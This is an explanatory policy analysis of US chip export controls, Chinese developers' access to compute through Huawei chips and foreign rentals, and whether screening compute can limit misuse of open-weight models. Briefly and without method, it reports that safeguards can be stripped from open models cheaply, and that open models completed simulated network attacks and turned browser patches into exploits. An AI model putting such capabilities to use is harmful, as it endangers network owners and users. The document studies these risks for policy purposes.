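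In September 2026, DeepSeek announced that it was replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's Ascend chips in its infrastructure. According to ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative* (2026), DeepSeek had little choice because no new supplies of advanced American chips were reaching China. Chinese officials had recently offered DeepSeek permission to buy some H200s for training, so the company may still want Nvidia's chips for its hardest work.

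DeepSeek turned to Huawei when it could no longer count on Nvidia, which supports Huang's prediction. But the case weakens another part of the argument for selling, the claim that software built for Nvidia's CUDA platform keeps developers dependent for long. The failed training run shows that leaving Nvidia was difficult, but the later switch suggests that a skilled developer can overcome much of that difficulty.

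DeepSeek may not be typical, since it has unusually good engineers, but other Chinese companies are also trying to use Chinese chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is buggier and less well documented.

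CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, could improve as more developers use it, because demanding customers run into problems that Huawei's engineers then fix. Chinese developers may also share more about their models with Huawei than American developers share with Nvidia, because many already publish their work. Epoch AI thinks this process has only just begun and that CANN is still years behind CUDA.

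### Renting across the border

Chinese developers can also use Nvidia's chips without importing them, by renting them abroad. The best-documented renters are Tencent, which secured 15,000 Blackwell chips through the Japanese provider Datasection, and Alibaba, which rented much of Megaspeed's equipment in Southeast Asia. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, has been accused of training partly on restricted chips in Thailand. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) mentions the accusations without giving evidence, and China's embassy called them entirely unfounded.

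HeadTopics reports that BIS refused applications by ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. That is more than BIS approved for all Chinese buyers. The two companies wanted to obtain the chips themselves, so the applications are better evidence of their demand for compute abroad than of how much they rent.

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including legally bought chips, smuggled chips, Chinese chips and rentals. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million a few months earlier. Rentals are the least certain part of China's total. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy cites an estimate of 670,000 rented H100 equivalents, which, if correct, would be roughly a quarter of the total.

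Revenue estimates also suggest that chip rentals to Chinese customers matter more to Nvidia than licensed sales to China. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November limit on foreign data centers renting chips to Chinese customers to cut Nvidia's data center revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales to China at their recent pace would bring in less than $10 billion a year. But Kress told investors that the rule would not reduce Nvidia's total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the chips.

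Renting out chips also fits the theory of dependence better than selling them, because a Chinese developer that rents keeps using CUDA and has to keep paying, while one that buys an H200 owns it for years. But even a renter keeps the models it has trained.

### Would Huawei have grown as fast without controls?

Some of this evidence would look different depending on which side is right, and some would look the same either way.

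| What happened | What supporters of sales would expect | What opponents would expect | Which side it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales stayed near zero after Washington agreed to allow them again | Customers come back to Nvidia | Beijing keeps customers away | Opponents |
| DeepSeek moved to Ascend when Nvidia's supply became unreliable | Refusals drive developers to Huawei | Developers move to Huawei even while they can buy from Nvidia | Supporters, though it also shows that developers can switch |
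| Huawei cannot meet demand in China | Huawei has room to sell more when Nvidia leaves | Huawei sells all it can make whether or not Nvidia competes | Opponents, until Huawei can make more |
| Beijing offered H200s for training but wanted Chinese chips for running models | American chips spread through the whole industry | Beijing imports only what China can't make well | Opponents |
| Buyers pay three times last year's price for an H200 server | Developers want Nvidia's chips | Developers want any good chip | Neither |
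| China's chip industry grew quickly after 2022 | Controls gave it customers | State support gave it money and customers | Neither |

Chinese chipmakers had government support and would probably have grown after 2022 with or without export controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rule, and demand for AI chips then soared around the world. Supporters of sales often point to the growth in the last row. An Nvidia spokesperson, for example, told The Indian Express that Chinese makers of workstation chips had enjoyed "unprecedented growth since 2022", when the controls began.

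Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018, four years before the controls on AI chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already aimed at self-reliance, and that Beijing restricts foreign companies' access to its market as Chinese companies become more capable.

Supporters of chip sales can reasonably reply that Washington's interruption of sales may have convinced Chinese officials that they could not rely on American suppliers. Beijing let Chinese companies order billions of dollars' worth of H20s until Washington stopped the sales in April 2025, and it discouraged purchases only after Washington relented. But Beijing's later treatment of the H200 fits the pattern that the Congressional Research Service describes somewhat better. If officials had worried mainly about reliability, they would have had the most reason to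 keep American chips out of training, where DeepSeek found it hardest to switch. They were prepared to allow H200s for training anyway.

Whether controls helped Huawei also depends on the type of control. Limits on finished chips give it customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia, but it can't make enough chips for them because of limits on memory and chipmaking machines. Without either type, Huawei could have used TSMC's best production lines and Korean memory, so its chips would probably be much better today, but it would have had to compete with Nvidia for every customer.

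A more realistic alternative is to sell China more finished chips and keep the limits on memory and chipmaking machines. Huawei's output in 2026 would then probably be about the same, because it would still depend on how much memory Huawei could get. Nvidia's chips would mostly add to China's total supply.

Sales could still slow Huawei in less direct ways. Competition from Nvidia would probably force it to lower its prices, which would leave it less money for research. Leading developers would also train on Nvidia's chips and use Ascend mainly to run models, so Huawei's engineers would learn less about training. These effects could matter a lot by 2030, when memory may no longer limit Huawei so tightly. But they depend on Beijing allowing enough imports to threaten Huawei, which it has so far refused to do.

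The November limit on renting should provide better evidence, because it could cut Chinese developers off from a large amount of American computing power at once when the license deadline passes in February 2027. If opponents of sales are right, Chinese developers will have to train less, because Huawei has no spare chips to offer them. If supporters are right, those developers will assign more engineers to Ascend, and CANN will improve faster than it has so far. Both could happen, with Chinese developers losing compute in 2027 and Huawei becoming stronger a few years later.

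## What can screening achieve once model weights are public?

Even if Chinese developers lose many of their rented chips in February 2027, the models they have already published will stay available, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them. People who download a model still need chips to run it, but often too few to give any supplier a reason to ask questions.

### Four reasons to want compute

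Customers mainly want compute to train a new model, adapt an existing one, run a model for a few users, or run it for millions. Publishing a model's weights makes the most difference to customers with few users.

Take a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, stored at four bits each. A byte is eight bits, so the weights take up:

1 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 500 billion bytes, or 500 GB

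A server with eight H100s has 8 × 80 = 640 GB of chip memory, so the whole model fits on one machine. The eight chips have a combined TPP of about 127,000, roughly 1% of the export rule's threshold of 12 million. At 2024 prices, the server would rent for less than $20 an hour.

The server also needs memory for the intermediate results a model stores as it reads and writes. The model keeps these for all the text in a conversation, separately for each user. The 140 GB left over in this example might be enough for a small team, but not for thousands of people at once.

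The largest open models need more hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Spheron, a company that rents out AI chips, puts the published files at about 1,561 GB, so K3 needs four servers of eight H100s or one server of eight B300s. Either option comes to about 4% of the licensing threshold. A Chinese company could rent enough H100s abroad to run 23 copies of K3 before the data center needed a license.

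A user with a consumer graphics card can run small models without a data center or cloud provider. Models that fit on such a card match the performance of frontier models within a year, according to an August 2025 Epoch AI finding listed in its *Open-weight models*.

Serving millions of people takes far more chips, because the work grows with the number of users. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose the trillion-parameter model uses 50 billion, and ten million people each get through 100,000 tokens a day. That is a lot for someone chatting with a model but little for someone whose AI agents write software. The daily total is:

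2 × 50 billion × 10 million × 100,000 = 10^23 operations

An H100 working at 20% of its peak speed performs about 1.7 × 10^19 operations a day, so the service needs about 5,900 of them, almost eight times the threshold. Some services are much larger. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, 40 times as many as in this example, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

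A supplier can therefore still refuse a company that wants to offer a published model to the mass market. Medium-sized services are harder to identify. According to the hosting company Northflank, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a commercial K3 service, and 64 B300s amount to 29% of the threshold.

The cost of adapting a model depends on how much the customer wants to change. A user can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese open model for a few thousand dollars of compute, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. At 2024 prices, that amount would rent an eight-H100 server for a week or two.

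Additional training can turn published weights into a much better model. Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to additional training, in an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Training on that scale probably takes many more chips than removing safeguards does, but another developer could start from the same published weights without having to train the base model.

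Published weights help least when a developer wants to train a new model from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. A developer that stayed just below the export threshold and used its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did for V3 would need about nine months to perform that many operations, not counting the experiments that come before a final training run. GPT-5 took about 11 times as many operations as K2.5.

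### How far are open models behind?

A supplier that screens the developers of closed models can keep an ability out of general circulation only until someone publishes an open-weight model that has it too. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general measure of ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that it was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

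The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Measured this way, the gap grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open model, then drops suddenly, so a single reading can mislead.

Other researchers have measured the gap in specific skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied hacking ability in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

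| Source | Date | What was measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking ability (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability (GLM-5.2) | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |

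AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed models in hacking ability, so they were catching up.

The 93-day figure probably understates how far open models are behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide, because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

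### Export controls on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the first US export control on the weights of advanced AI models. It covered closed models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and exempted models with published weights. Publishing weights makes them available to everyone at once, which leaves officials no later transfer to license.

BIS did not enforce its control on model weights, so the control had little chance to make a difference. The November 2026 rule removed it, along with a related rule on foreign-produced items, according to Holland & Knight. The United States still controls the chips used to train models, but no longer has a specific control on the finished weights. An American developer installing a closed model in a foreign data center may need a license for the chips there, but no longer needs one for the weights under this control.

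On 16 October 2026, China proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but has a similar exemption for technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. It also promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some future releases could need permission. China might be able to stop Moonshot from publishing a successor to Kimi K3, although it could not recall K3 itself.

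Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A ban on new open-weight releases would cut their supply more directly than anything an American chip company could do. But China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", so Beijing has a reason to let developers keep releasing open-weight models.

### American companies that run Chinese models

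US rules limit the chips that Chinese developers can get, but American companies can freely use Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of American token requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, and its data leaves out companies that run models on their own hardware.

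Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, investigated this use for seven months and published their report on 20 November 2026. They looked closely at three companies:

- Airbnb uses models from Alibaba in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. It had said earlier that most of its AI work ran on American models, and that it used Chinese ones only through approved American providers.
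- DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models. It told the committees that it treats their outputs as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering.
- Anysphere built a model for its coding tool, Cursor, on top of Kimi K2.5. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor now plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

The companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token, and a company can adapt an open model to its own data. Harvey, an American legal AI firm, recently built its first in-house model on Kimi K3, according to Global Times' *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*.

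American compute suppliers make money from this demand. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud added six open-weight models, all from Chinese developers (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). Two came from Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, but a cloud provider that downloads Zhipu's published models isn't exporting anything to the company.

K3 became available to Microsoft's cloud customers through Fireworks in July, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Nvidia offers the model for its Blackwell chips, and AMD published instructions for running it on a single eight-chip server. Both companies sell more chips when a model that needs this much memory becomes popular.

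Some of the money that American cloud providers earn from Kimi K3 may go to its Chinese developer, Moonshot. In August, Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's revenue from the model, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Amazon added K3 in September, and etnet's *亞馬遜官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi與海外雲廠商分成模式正式落地* describes this as the start of revenue sharing but doesn't give Moonshot's share. American cloud providers could then be helping to pay for the compute Moonshot uses to train its next model.

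Export screening can do little about American use of Chinese open-weight models, because suppliers have no duty to ask which model an American company runs. Garbarino and Moolenaar therefore propose restricting users, by barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Such a list could reveal that a product contains a renamed Chinese model.

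A general ban would be harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, says it could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech because the models are freely available online. Uren also considers the report vague about the security risks American companies face when they use these models, and thinks commercial dependence is the bigger danger. Some new Chinese licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

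The chairmen concluded that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete at the price and performance customers wanted. Eleven days later, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters. By Raschka's measure, Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the chairmen may still be right about performance.

### Does publication make screening pointless?

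Even if suppliers refuse a thousand dangerous customers, all of them can get a similar model if one developer anywhere obtains enough compute to train it and publishes its weights. Based on available measurements, they would wait three to ten months. They could then misuse the model for so little money that no supplier would notice.

Tests of hacking ability support this argument. AISI had models attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 usually got stuck about a third of the way through, but the models' safeguards did little to hinder the attempts. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

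Attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, they used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. To catch such attackers, a supplier would have to vet everyone who rents even a single server, including universities and start-ups, and it would still miss anyone who used their own hardware.

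Suppliers can do very little to stop small-scale misuse of models that are already public, but screening can still limit how widely a customer uses a model. A criminal group may need only one working attack, while an army or a large company may want thousands of copies running all day, which takes many chips.

A delay of a few months can also be valuable. AISI says the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. By September, according to the House chairmen, an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks at a comparable level. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview therefore had about five months to prepare, and would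 have had about eight if screening had delayed Zhipu by another three months.

### Does screening of training matter more?

The developer of a closed model can monitor and ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. A supplier can therefore influence an open model only before or during training. Refusing to supply the developer at that stage can also have more effect than refusing any one user, because it may keep the model from everyone.

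This argument is persuasive only if a shortage of compute slows the developers of open models. The first reports suggest that it does. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases because it lost access to advanced chips. It adds that the gap between Chinese and American models could grow to nine months. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on another Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

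It is too early to credit the export rule with much of that gap. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro two weeks before the rule took effect, and the February license deadline has not yet passed. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its tests in ways that lowered Chinese models' scores. DeepSeek's move to Huawei's chips may make up for some of the lost compute.

Another possible cause is a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He also made the accusation about restricted chips in Thailand, which he said Moonshot may have used for training. Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance.

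If Kratsios is right about the chips, screening failed with the developer of one of the strongest open models at the time. If he is right about distillation, chip suppliers could control only part of what Moonshot needed, and Anthropic's checks on its customers also mattered.

A supplier that looks only for very large training runs could also miss a developer that uses less compute to improve a published base model, such as GLM-5.3. As published models get better, developers need less additional training to reach a given dangerous ability, so a threshold based on the compute needed to train a model from scratch becomes less useful.

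Export rules also select developers by nationality, which makes little sense as a way to prevent misuse of public weights. A foreign army or a criminal can download Ergo as easily as Kimi K3. Safety-based vetting would apply to American developers too, but it could easily miss Amazon, which can train models on its own chips.

The House chairmen want more American open models and propose a national initiative that would offer developers public computing power. The government would then be a compute supplier and could require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before they publish it.
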